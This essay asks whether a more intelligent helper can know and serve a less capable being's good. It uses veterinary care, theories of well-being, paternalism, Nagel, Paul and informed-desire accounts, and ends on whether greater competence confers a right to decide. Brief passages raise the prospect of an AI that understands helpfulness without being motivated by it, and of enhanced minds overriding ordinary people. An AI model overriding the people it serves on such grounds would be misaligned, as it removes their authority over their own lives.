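# Can a more capable mind serve the interests of a less capable one?

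## What the question asks

Parents make decisions for infants, owners for pets, and relatives and courts for adults who can no longer choose for themselves. AI systems increasingly act for people too, and are now better than those people at some kinds of reasoning. Does being more intelligent than another being put you in a position to serve its interests? Philosophers, lawyers, animal scientists and computer scientists have mostly taken up this question separately. In this report, the helper is the more capable party and the one served is the less capable party. The one served has interests, or a good of its own, meaning whatever makes its life go well for it, as distinct from whatever makes it useful to somebody else.

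A vet treating a dog's infected ear knows what the infection is, what it will turn into without treatment and which drops will clear it. The dog knows none of this. It trembles and, when the vet reaches for its ear, tries to get off the table. Such fear is common. *Investigating risk factors that predict a dog’s fear during veterinary consultations* (Edwards, Hazel and colleagues, 2019) analysed 26,555 questionnaires in which owners reported mild to moderate fear at veterinary examinations in 41% of dogs and severe or extreme fear in another 14%. *Effects of Changing Veterinary Handling Techniques on Canine Behaviour and Physiology* reports that 13.3% of dogs at one German animal hospital had to be dragged or carried into the building.

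Most people would tell the vet to carry on, and they may well be right. The vet certainly knows more about ears, but a veterinary degree does not settle how bad the fear is for this particular dog, whether it will still be afraid next time, or whether clearing a mild infection is worth two weeks of drops, each one a fight. Despite their knowledge, vets have often concentrated on physical health and pain and treated signs of distress as a normal part of a visit, even though that distress mattered to the dog.

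### Knowing, caring and being entitled to decide

The question combines three others: whether the helper knows what is good for the other, whether the helper is moved to serve that good, and whether the helper may decide. The answers can differ, as they do in veterinary care. Gray and Fordyce (2020) point out in *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ‘Best Interests’ Decision-Making for Medical Treatment* that an owner can be devoted to a flat-faced dog and see no problem in its laboured breathing. A vet whose bonus rises with turnover can know that a dog needs no operation and recommend one anyway. A neighbour who is a vet and is fond of the dog still may not walk in and treat it.

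Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A very clever helper might therefore understand your interests and have no wish to advance them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* applies this idea to current AI systems. Because these systems train first on a vast amount of human writing, they plausibly learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, but they could know what helpfulness means without being motivated by it.

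People often have the authority to decide for reasons that have little to do with what they know. *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine* argues that when vets defer to an owner's wishes, as doctors defer to a patient's, they protect the owner's property rights and do nothing to protect the animal. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, hold that power over a pet must be justified by the pet's own interests, so the owner's wish for company cannot count towards the justification. They conclude that pet keeping fails this test and ought to end. Whether or not that conclusion is right, an owner could know everything about a dog's good and still have to justify their power over it on those terms.

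### The argument and its two readings

The argument that intelligence is not enough is about knowledge. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To serve a being reliably, a helper must know what is good for it.
2. What is good for a being depends partly on how things feel to it and on what it cares about.
3. Reasoning ability alone does not reveal how things feel to another being or what it cares about.
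4. So being more intelligent than another being is not enough to serve it.

Premise 1 needs the word "reliably", because a helper can do good by luck. The premise has most force where the helper decides in the other's place, since someone who picks a dog's route needs to know more about the dog's good than someone who opens the gate and lets the dog choose. In premise 3 the important word is "alone". A mind that had never met a dog or read about one could not deduce from logic and arithmetic that dogs dislike having their ears handled. But we can't infer from the premise how well the same mind would do after years of observing dogs.

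The weak reading of the conclusion is that intelligence alone isn't enough to know another's good, and the helper also needs something else, perhaps evidence, long acquaintance or a similar body. The strong reading is that the helper can't know another's good, however intelligent it is and however much evidence it has. The premises above support only the weak reading. The strong reading also requires that nothing observable from outside reveals what another being feels or cares about. That seems false as a general claim, since a vet who finds several broken bones in a cat knows that the cat is in pain. A narrower claim, that the helper can never fully know another's good, is harder to dismiss.

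The weak reading is worth stating, even if it sounds obvious, because it rules out inferring that a helper knows what is good for you just because it is much cleverer than you. It leaves open what else the helper needs and how hard that is to get.

One can resist even the weak reading by defining "intelligence" more broadly. Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) describes a superintelligence that would understand the subjective side of minds as well as the formal side. It would feel others' pain as its own and so could not wantonly hurt them. Under this definition, the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 3, which is only about reasoning. The definition also merges knowing with caring, since feeling another's pain as your own gives you a motive as well as information. It leaves open whether any actual helper, however good at reasoning, is intelligent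 in this sense.

### What a helper would have to find out

Premise 2 depends on what makes a life go well. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted the answers into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes this classification, but it is useful here because the helper's task is different under each kind of theory.

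For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The helper must therefore find out how things feel to the one it serves, including, in Jeremy Bentham's version, how intense each feeling is and how long it lasts. A vet would have to weigh minutes of terror on the table against weeks of earache, without a direct measure of either. Even among humans, it is unclear what the helper should measure, since eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share a single pleasant feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats Robert Nozick's experience machine as the weightiest objection to hedonism. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know you were on it. If you think something is missing from that life, a helper who knew exactly how everything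 felt to you would still not know everything that is good for you.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, so the helper needs to know what the person wants and which of those desires count. Présent desires alone will not do, because a boy whose mother has banned him from a nightclub might hold a gun to his own head and want to pull the trigger to spite her. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not work either. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning. An addict would satisfy a great many desires to no benefit. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves the drug problem, but the case of the orphan monk is still a difficulty. This young man has trained for the monastery since he was very small. He is free to become a cook or a gardener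 instead, but he chooses to stay without any conception of either life.

So some theorists turn to informed desires, meaning what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Each revision of the theory gives the helper more to find out. A clever helper seems most useful when informed desires are what count, because it may know facts that the person lacks. But it must still work out how this person, with these concerns, would respond to those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being adds that, on a desire theory, something you would want only if you were informed does you no good as long as you do not actually want it.

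Premise 2 is most vulnerable to objective list theories, which hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for you whether or not you enjoy or want them. A helper could learn that these things are good for you without consulting you. Perfectionists explain the list by what perfects a being's nature, and an expert on dogs might know that better than any dog does. Premise 2 still holds on "hybrid" theories, which count the items on the list only when the person enjoys or wants them, and it also holds if the list includes running one's own life. In any case, it would be strange to leave freedom from pain and fear off a list for dogs.

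The most common view among philosophers is that a single theory of well-being covers every being whose life can go well or badly. Others defend separate theories for children and adults, or for humans and other animals. A vet who judges a dog's life by a list of what is good for humans is probably assuming the first view without meaning to.

### Rules for deciding on another's behalf

Even if we settled the theory of well-being, we would still not know who may interfere with whom. A person can hold very demanding views about what makes a life good and also think that nobody should force such a life on anyone.

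Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* breaks it into three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the helper acts only because they believe it will benefit the person. The consent condition is a little wider than "against their will" because it can cover someone who never has the chance to object, such as a widow whose doctor tells her that her husband died instantly when he died horribly.

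Some paternalists interfere only with means. They would make you wear a seatbelt if you prefer safety to convenience. Others would also override ends, and make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really does value the feel of the wind more than his safety. Interfering with means requires knowing what works, given what the person already wants, and a more intelligent helper has an obvious advantage there. Overriding someone's ends means claiming to know what is good for them better than they do, and John Stuart Mill thought the state could seldom claim that about an adult.

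When a person cannot make a decision, somebody else has to make it for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out two legal standards for doing so. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the person, and under substituted judgement, what the person would have chosen if able. Lawyers generally prefer substituted judgement, out of respect for autonomy, and fall back on best interests when there is too little information to apply it. Substituted judgement cannot be applied to someone who has never been able to make such decisions, because there is no fact about what an infant or a dog would have chosen regarding its own surgery. The decision then has to rest on best interests, which can be specific to the individual. A child who cannot weigh up two treatments may still care intensely about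 dancing, and whoever chooses for her ought to know which treatment would end it.

The standard is even less definite for animals. *Reconciling Autonomy and Beneficence in Treatment Decision-Making for Companion Animal Patients* notes that the 2017 code of conduct for British vets mentions an animal's "best interests" four times without explaining the term. Gray and Fordyce tried to define it using factors from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In their worked example, a car has hit a nine-month-old cat, and her owner cannot afford to have her fractures repaired. The practice can operate at a much reduced rate, or take her over, operate and find her a new home, or put her down. The first two options involve the same surgery, but Gray and Fordyce judge the first better for the cat because she has a bond with her owner and enjoys exploring his garden and the neighbourhood, which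 a medical examination would not show.

They also report a more basic doubt from Baines, a writer on children's medicine, that objective best interests may not exist, or may exist but be impossible to discover. Only the second possibility is a case of ignorance, because if objective best interests don't exist, there is nothing for a more capable helper to find.

### Checking the helper's judgement

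A helper can be wrong, so there has to be something to check its judgement against. Four yardsticks are in common use.

The most direct evidence of a less capable mind's interests is what it chooses when it has a choice, and scientists who run preference tests on animals rely on this. But a choice is informative only as far as the chooser understands the options. A dog that bolts from the vet's table, for example, doesn't know what an untreated ear infection will be like in a month.

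A helper can also ask people what they want, and researchers who test how well relatives speak for patients usually compare the relatives' answers with the patients' own. But a person's answers can change with their condition. A woman who identifies strongly with her intellect might write, while healthy, that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. She might later develop dementia, lose that concern, and enjoy gardening and music. Both attitudes are sincerely hers, and the helper cannot tell from either which to follow.

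Bodily signs need no language, but the same sign can have different causes. Signs of fear in dogs can resemble those of pain, illness and some neurological conditions, according to Edwards and colleagues, and *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* warns that the stress of a vet visit can distort physiological measurements. Published estimates of the share of dogs that become stressed or fearful at the vet's range from 10% to 78.5%. Edwards and colleagues attribute much of that range to differences in which signs the researchers used, who measured them and in which room.

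The last yardstick is whether the one being helped later approves of the decision, as grown children sometimes thank their parents for piano lessons. But the helper may have manufactured that approval. Owners shape a pet's character and behaviour through training and habituation, which Healey and Pepper call educative power. A dog that stands still for its drops after a month of practice may have stopped minding them, or it may have learned that struggling doesn't help. Because the four yardsticks go wrong in different ways, a judgement that meets several deserves more trust than a judgement that meets only one.

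### More capable at what?

One mind can be more capable than another in some areas and not in others, although "more capable" suggests a single scale. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, makes this point about people who think they know better. Someone may believe she is a better judge than her friend about money but not about diet, and so feel inclined to interfere with his spending but not with his meals.

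Similarly, someone who reasons better may know less about a particular life. A vet knows more about medicine than a dog's owner does, but the owner has seen the dog every day for years and knows its temperament, its pleasures and what upsets it. This is why Gray and Fordyce want the two to have an equal say. But familiarity can keep an owner from noticing that the dog is obese, which a vet would see at once. The dog would do worse than either of them on any test of reasoning, but only the dog feels what is happening in its ear.

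General knowledge about dogs is not enough either, at least according to the owners' questionnaires. Edwards and colleagues tried to predict each dog's fear at the vet's from facts anyone could look up, including its breed group, weight, origin and past work, and whether it was the owner's first dog. Together these explained about 7% of the variation in fear, so a helper who knew all of them would still be mostly guessing about a particular dog. The researchers suspect that the surroundings and the way people behave towards the dog matter more, and a helper has to be in the room to observe those.

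## Arguments about whether a smarter mind can know another's good

Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that an outsider can know what is good for you, though few of them were thinking about outsiders more intelligent than you. Mill was worried about the voting public, Thomas Nagel about the relation between mind and brain, and L. A. Paul about couples deciding whether to have a baby. Their arguments still apply to a more intelligent helper, but some are weaker in that case.

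### Mill on knowing your own life

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) rests partly on the claim that people know their own feelings and circumstances best: "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the person in front of them. Mill thought the public often did worse, enforcing its own tastes without considering the good of the people it interfered with. One of his examples was the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power.

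Mill's comparison doesn't depend on intelligence. Ordinary people know more about their own lives because they are living them, and a brilliant neighbor is no better placed to know about them than any other neighbor. Mill's argument is therefore a good one for the weak reading, on which intelligence alone isn't enough. But "means of knowledge" are only evidence, and someone with the best evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a patient knows better than any doctor how their chest feels, but might still mistake a heart attack for indigestion.

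Psychologists and economists have since documented predictable mistakes that people make about their own lives. In a 2006 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that American gym members who had chosen a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They therefore paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The members knew how they felt about exercise far better than any economist did, but many were apparently wrong about how often they would go, and someone with only the attendance records could have corrected them.

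Sarah Conly used findings of this kind to defend coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often choose badly by the standard of their own goals, that warning them does not help enough, and that the state may therefore sometimes ban the bad option, such as cigarettes. Whether the state has the right to do that is a separate question. Her claim about knowledge requires only that outsiders can sometimes see that people's actions will defeat their own goals.

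A smarter mind can often know another's good, but not because it is smarter. Cholbi points out that someone who interferes because you lack willpower need not think their own willpower is any stronger. They need only believe that they are better placed to help you get what you want. For example, an economist who studies gym attendance may be able to help you exercise more, even if they never use their own gym membership.

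The reply to Mill is also much stronger for means than for ends. Choosing the flat fee is a mistake only if the member wanted to pay less for the same visits. A member who chose it because having already paid gets her out of the house has made no mistake, but nobody could tell her apart from the others by attendance records alone. Counting her choice as a mistake would be a small example of what Mill warned about, a general presumption misapplied to an individual. A helper that had watched her for years might well recognize her reason. Mill was writing about legislators and neighbours who see a life "merely from without", and his argument is weaker against a helper that has detailed records of one person's circumstances. It holds up better for feelings, which leave fewer records.

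### Nagel on other kinds of mind

Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974, reissued 2024) argues that some minds cannot know what some feelings are like, however closely they look. On Nagel's account, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and presumably there is something it is like to be a bat. But most bats navigate by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and humans have no sense that works like this. You can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, but at best you will imagine what this would be like for you, while Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

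We can only imagine using material from our own experience, and in this case we don't have it. Nagel concludes that only a being sufficiently similar to another can take up its point of view and grasp what its experience is like. The less similar they are, the less success we should expect. He thinks the problem arises between people too, since he cannot grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person cannot grasp his.

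Nagel's essay is about whether science can explain the mind in physical terms, and the bat is one step in the argument. He also reverses the example and imagines intelligent bats or Martians studying us. He writes that they might learn more about the human brain than we ever will, but the structure of their minds might still prevent them from grasping what it is like to be human. If so, greater intelligence would not make up for having minds unlike ours.

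Nagel accepts that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but thinks we can't know the specific character of those feelings. A helper may not need to know it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) distinguish the character of an experience from its value to the one who has it, and argue that we can often judge the value without knowing the character. They describe a dog called Sparky bounding about on a beach, diving into the sea after a tennis ball and chasing a seagull, his tail wagging the whole time. None of us knows what it is like to be Sparky, but anyone can see that he is having a good time. Similarly, people who have never been tortured can be quite sure that it would be terrible.

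This seems right about dogs, but it is less clear that it would work for a Martian. When we watch Sparky, we rely on much that humans and dogs have in common. We don't have tails, but people learned to read a dog's wagging because it came with signs of pleasure they already recognised. A Martian without anything like pleasure or pain would have no such starting point. It could record that humans snatch their hands away from flames and correctly conclude that we are better off without burns. But humans also flinch from injections, and the Martian might struggle to work out why it should respect one kind of avoidance and override the other.

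It is easier to see that an experience is good or bad than to see how good or bad it is. You can tell from Sparky's behaviour on the beach that he likes it there, but you may not be able to tell whether an hour of it is worth a car journey that makes him sick. Most practical decisions involve trade-offs like this, and they get harder as the experience gets stranger. If equipment in a wildlife hospital gave off a high-pitched noise that only the bats could hear, the staff could measure its frequency precisely. It would be much harder to tell whether the noise was a slight nuisance to the bats or close to unbearable, and the staff would have to judge from how the bats behaved when it stopped.

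In his preface to the 2024 edition, Nagel objects to readers who take him to mean that consciousness is beyond scientific understanding. The original essay ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts for describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. One might begin by trying to explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. Nagel thinks something would always be left out, but the structure of an experience might be easier to convey than its feel. A more intelligent mind seems more likely to develop such concepts. So even on Nagel's account, greater intelligence could help a mind understand experiences it cannot have, given enough information.

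### Paul on lives not yet lived

Mill's ordinary man or woman knows how their life feels now. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't know in advance how certain other lives would feel to them. Her example is the decision to have a first child, which people usually make by imagining what being a parent would be like. According to standard decision theory, a rational chooser works out the expected value of each option:

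expected value of an act = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Paul argues that a prospective parent doesn't know the values of the possible outcomes, whereas people who face a hard choice often complain that they don't know the probabilities. She compares the prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she does not know what it is like to see red, so Paul argues that she cannot know whether seeing it will be delightful or frightening, or how intense it will be. In Paul's terms, having a child is for most people both "epistemically transformative", because they can learn what it is like only by doing it, and "personally transformative", because it changes what it is like to be them,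 perhaps by replacing their core preferences.

More cautious methods of choosing have the same problem. To pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, you would need to know how bad each worst outcome would be, and Paul thinks you don't know this when deciding whether to become a parent.

The obvious reply is that you can ask people who have children. Dougherty and colleagues illustrate this with a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost nobody has had before going in. Thousands have tried it, every one of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what it is like inside, but it would still be reasonable for her to go in. Mixed testimony is less helpful but still usable. If half of those who try durian fruit quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each result a probability of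 0.5. If she scores liking it at +2 and mild nausea at −1, the expected value of trying it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so she should try some.

People can also reason from experiences they have already had. Paul borrows from David Lewis the claim that you can't know what Vegemite tastes like until you have tasted it. Even if that is true, if you know that it is very salty and savoury, and you have always found anchovies revolting, you can make a decent guess about whether you will like it. Similarly, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like are enough for a rational decision.

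Paul is uneasy about relying on surveys of parents to decide whether to have a child. Many of the studies she cites, which are now more than a decade old, found that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than people without. The results were mixed, and one study found greater satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Paul imagines a woman called Sally who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the figures. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally would be ignoring her own preferences.

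Dougherty and colleagues don't find such a decision bizarre, and they have the stronger argument. Someone who cancels a restaurant booking after reading the reviews is still trying to have a dinner she will enjoy. Sally's real difficulty is that the surveys give averages, and she can't tell from them whether she is typical. Mill had the same worry about general presumptions, but Sally's is about applying them to herself.

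Paul also concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you how to value the experience, you could use decision theory after all. Yet she doubts that even the duplicate could convey to you what being a parent was like. She therefore accepts that someone could tell you an experience's value without conveying what it is like. This matters more than she suggests, because her critics rely on the same distinction. The remaining disagreement is about how similar to you that person has to be.

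Paul's argument counts against Mill's insider at least as much as against a more intelligent helper, because Sally has no special knowledge of how she would feel as a mother. Her own mother might be a better judge. A helper that had read the accounts of a hundred thousand parents, and could pick out those who had been most like Sally before they had children, might be better still. The helper's intelligence gives it an advantage here, but only because those parents left written accounts.

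The harder part of Paul's case concerns changing preferences. She mentions evidence that having a child can change people's preferences so that they come to value a life they would previously have rated badly. Suppose the helper can foresee that Sally, who now longs to sail round the world, would be delighted with a child and stop caring about sailing, and that without the child she would sail and be glad of it. The helper still has to decide whether to judge these lives by the preferences she has now or by the ones she would acquire. More information about Sally may not settle that. Dougherty and colleagues agree that changing preferences are a problem for decision theory, but they regard it as an old problem, unrelated to not knowing what an experience is like.

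### Asking a better-informed version of yourself

One way to settle Sally's case would be to ask a version of Sally who knew what living each life was like. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a similar account of a person's good. Roughly, your good is whatever you would want yourself to want if you considered your present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains why Railton defined it so indirectly. A fully informed version of an uneducated labourer would have learned mathematics and might want only a difficult theorem to prove, which would be no use to the actual labourer. So Railton asks what the informed version would want the actual labourer to want.

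If Railton is right, a clever enough helper could learn what is good for you by working out what your informed self would advise. Some proposals for AI, such as coherent extrapolated volition, are similar. But Connie Rosati and David Sobel both doubted that your informed self could identify what is good for you.

Rosati worried partly that you might not care what the adviser wanted, because she held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes the friends feel, her adviser has to empathise with them. The woman herself may have little empathy, so she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him who is obsessed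 with chocolate would want it.

Critics have challenged Rosati's view in two ways. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for thinking that something can be good for you only if you are capable of caring about it, and concludes that none works. If he is right, the woman's indifference does not show that the adviser is wrong about her good. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, stays closer to Rosati and argues that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. If the woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself, but the argument does not help if she has no such wish.

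Rosati's other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy, because you remain the same person whichever you taste first. Norlin contrasts this with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no settled character on which to base a preference.

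Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways the adviser might sample the lives. It could live them one after another and remember them all. But an adviser who had already been a cook and a gardener could not experience the monastery as the orphan monk does, since the monk has no conception of any other life. Alternatively, the adviser could lose its memory before each new life. It would then experience each life properly, but its verdicts from different lives might contradict each other, and it is unclear which one to follow.

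These objections are strong against an adviser that has to be perfect. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake, and that no way of judging lives could meet that standard. Stephen Campbell, in a thesis that Gwern discusses, suggests having the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, much as people rank ice creams. Norlin requires less of the adviser, which would know everything the person herself is capable of knowing and no more.

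Norlin's version probably escapes the charge of incoherence, but it also makes a smarter helper less useful. If your good depends on what you would want if you knew everything you could understand, then anything the helper knows that you could never understand has no bearing on what you would want. That knowledge might still help the helper find means to your ends, but it could not show that your ends were wrong.

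Shemmer adds that the adviser would have to care about you, which being informed and rational doesn't guarantee. An informed self might want a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for you, out of something like spite. Railton could specify that the adviser is benevolent. But benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what Railton was trying to define, so the definition would be circular. The circularity matters less for a real helper, because it isn't defining well-being and can treat the imagined adviser's wishes as one more piece of evidence.

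If David Enoch is right, the only sensible way to use the informed self's wishes may be as evidence of what is good for you. In a 2005 passage that a commenter on Gwern's post quotes, he compares the informed self to a watch. We keep a watch's batteries charged because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, giving the informed self better information has an obvious point if it is trying to detect an independent fact about your good. Philosophers who think its wishes make things good for you need some other reason to inform it better. And if there is an independent fact, we still have to say what sort of fact it is.

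### What changes with the theory of well-being

Mill's argument is strongest if hedonism is true, because then your feelings are what count and you have the best access to them. A hedonist helper needs to know how pleasant or unpleasant the bat's life is, but not what echolocation is like, so Nagel's argument is a serious obstacle mainly when the helper has to weigh one unfamiliar feeling against another. Paul's argument is an obstacle for everyone when the feelings lie in the future.

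On a desire theory, Nagel's argument has almost no force. A Martian that had never felt anything could still find out that you want your daughter to be safe, because you say so and act accordingly. The helper's problem is deciding which desires to go by, as in the cases of Sally and the tactless friend. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, add that people's preferences are incoherent. They cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people reverse their choice between the same two options when the experimenter describes them differently. If you would prefer one treatment when the doctor talks about survival and another when she talks about death, there may be no single preference for the helper to discover. It would have to choose between your answers, and it couldn't justify the choice by claiming to know you better.

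Objective list theories give the least support to the argument about intelligence, because a helper could know what is on the list without meeting you. It would need to meet you to find out whom you could be friends with, but that is a question about means. Many philosophers resist objective lists for this reason. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire theories as the thought that the standards for judging your life must not be completely alien to your own ends. Anyone who finds that thought persuasive has reason to think a helper needs facts about you in particular to know what is good for you.

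None of these theories supports the strong reading, that a helper can't know another's good no matter how much evidence it has. Hedonists can use outward signs of pleasure and pain as evidence, desire theorists can use what people say and do, and objective list theorists need little evidence of either kind.

### Parents and babies

Parents' care of young children is the most familiar evidence against the strong reading. A three-month-old baby can't speak, knows almost nothing and has a mind very different from an adult's, yet ordinary parents manage to feed it, comfort it and keep it alive. They may succeed because they are far more intelligent than the baby.

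Intelligence is certainly part of the reason parents can look after babies. A parent can plan, remember when the last feed was, and read the instructions on a bottle of medicine. But intelligence doesn't explain why parents do better than other adults. In 2022, Siloé Corvin and colleagues played adults recordings of babies crying from mild discomfort at bath time and from pain during vaccinations. Parents of young babies could tell the two kinds of cry apart, even when they had never heard the baby before, but adults with no experience of looking after babies could not do so reliably. The parents were presumably no cleverer than the other adults, but they had spent months listening to cries and finding out what had caused them.

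Parents seem to learn what a baby needs from feedback. A parent who guesses that the baby is hungry offers milk, and within a minute or so the baby either settles or keeps screaming. Few helpers get such quick and honest corrections, and parents get dozens of them a day. Closeness matters because it keeps the parent in the room to receive them and gives the parent a reason to keep trying. Mill thought that other people's interest in your well-being was generally trifling compared with your own, but he made an exception for strong personal attachment.

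Shared nature is harder to separate out, because every human parent has it. Parents don't remember being three months old, but they have been hungry, cold and tired, and they try those explanations first when a baby cries. A zookeeper who raises an orphaned bat by hand also gets feedback and is close to the animal all day, but has many more possible problems to consider and less idea where to begin. Keepers still manage to raise orphaned bats, so it seems likely that similarity mostly saves time, at least for needs such as food and warmth that show in behaviour.

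Feedback also has limits. Babies often sleep soundly on their fronts, and for decades many parents put them down that way, often on medical advice. Everything a parent could observe suggested that it suited the baby. Researchers then compared babies who had died suddenly in their sleep with babies who had not, and found that sleeping on the front raised the risk. No parent could have learned this from watching one baby, because it took data from many families and people who knew how to analyse them. A more intelligent helper ought to be especially good at finding dangers like this, which are too rare or too slow to show up in a single life.

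Parents' claim to know what is good for their children also weakens as the children get older and the decisions get larger. A mother who chooses a school or a religion for her son will wait years to learn whether she chose well, and by then the choice will have helped to form the son who judges it. Mill observed that each generation controls the whole upbringing of the next, and that its best efforts in individual cases are not always its most successful. He excluded children from his argument about liberty, so he did not have to say how much their parents know. The evidence about cries and milk shows that parents know a good deal about what a baby needs today, but it is poor evidence that they know what will make the child's life go well at forty.

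The strong reading is false for any helper that is as close and as similar to the one it serves as a parent is to a baby. It is less obviously false for a helper with nothing like our feelings, although even that helper could learn what people want from what they say and do. None of the replies refutes the weak reading, though it may be false on a plain objective list theory. Each reply describes someone who knows another's good from evidence, such as attendance records, testimony, a wagging tail or several months of crying, rather than from reasoning alone.

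One might object that an intelligent helper would collect whatever evidence it lacked. Muehlhauser and Helm report that AI researchers tend to think of machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. A machine with high intelligence in this sense and the goal of serving you would by definition be good at finding out what you needed. This is fair, but the machine would have to find out much as parents do, by watching, trying things and noticing when it was wrong. If it relied on reasoning alone, it would be like the adults in Corvin's study who had never looked after a baby.

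## Arguments about whether a gap in ability gives a right to decide

A helper that has watched you for years might know better than you do what is good for you, and want you to have it. If you were about to refuse an operation that it correctly believed would make your life better, would it have the right to operate anyway?

Most people would say that a more capable helper has no right to decide for an adult who has thought the matter over, but does have a right to decide for a four-year-old. The helper knows just as much in both cases, so its knowledge can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is that the adult is competent to decide and the child is not. But if another mind reasoned better than adults by as much as adults reason better than four-year-olds, it is not obvious why it should treat adults differently from how adults treat children.

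### Wikler's challenge

The American philosopher and medical ethicist Daniel Wikler raised this problem in a 1979 article about adults with mild intellectual disabilities. Courts and relatives stop some of these adults from signing contracts or managing their own money, to protect them from harm. Wikler asked what entitles anyone to do this. If the answer is that most people are better at foreseeing consequences, then exceptionally gifted people could claim the same right over everybody else.

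He considered two views of competence. On a relative view, you may decide for someone if you are sufficiently more able than they are, so the gifted would have a good case for running ordinary people's lives. On a threshold view, anyone above a certain level of ability may decide for themselves, and nobody gains authority over them by being further above it. A tenant who understands that she must pay the rent on the first of the month and can't keep a dog is competent to sign her lease. A lawyer who understands the lease far better has no right to sign or refuse it on her behalf.

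The threshold view fits what most people think about leases. But how much ability someone needs depends on how difficult the decisions are. Wikler observed that intelligence is a bigger advantage in New York than on a farm, so someone might manage alone on the farm but not in New York. People also partly control how difficult the decisions are, since ordinary people wrote the contracts and designed the tax forms that some of their neighbours can't follow.

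About thirty years later, Wikler returned to the problem in a chapter on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other ways of improving how people think. He imagined a large population as far above today's ordinary adults as those adults are above people whom courts now treat as incompetent. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) report in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the book containing the chapter, that he tentatively concludes that the enhanced could rightly restrict everyone else and, at least under certain circumstances, might even have a duty to. Wikler accepts that all competent people might deserve the same civic status, but ordinary people might no longer count as competent.

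Even if ordinary people couldn't cope in such a society, it wouldn't follow that the enhanced should decide for them. If your neighbours replaced every staircase in town with a climbing wall and you couldn't reach the library, they would owe you a staircase and would have no reason to keep you at home. Similarly, ordinary people today could often simplify a form or help somebody fill it in instead of taking the decision away. This reply has limits, since some complexity is useful. The enhanced might have a treatment that works only if the patient makes a long series of difficult choices, with no simpler version available.

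### What competence consists of

In 2023 the philosopher Michael Gentzel used classical liberalism to defend ordinary people against Wikler's argument. He says this tradition allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't allow enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability. How good this answer is depends on what competence consists of. It works well if competence is a fixed standard that ordinary adults meet, but less well if they can stop meeting it when everyone around them gets cleverer.

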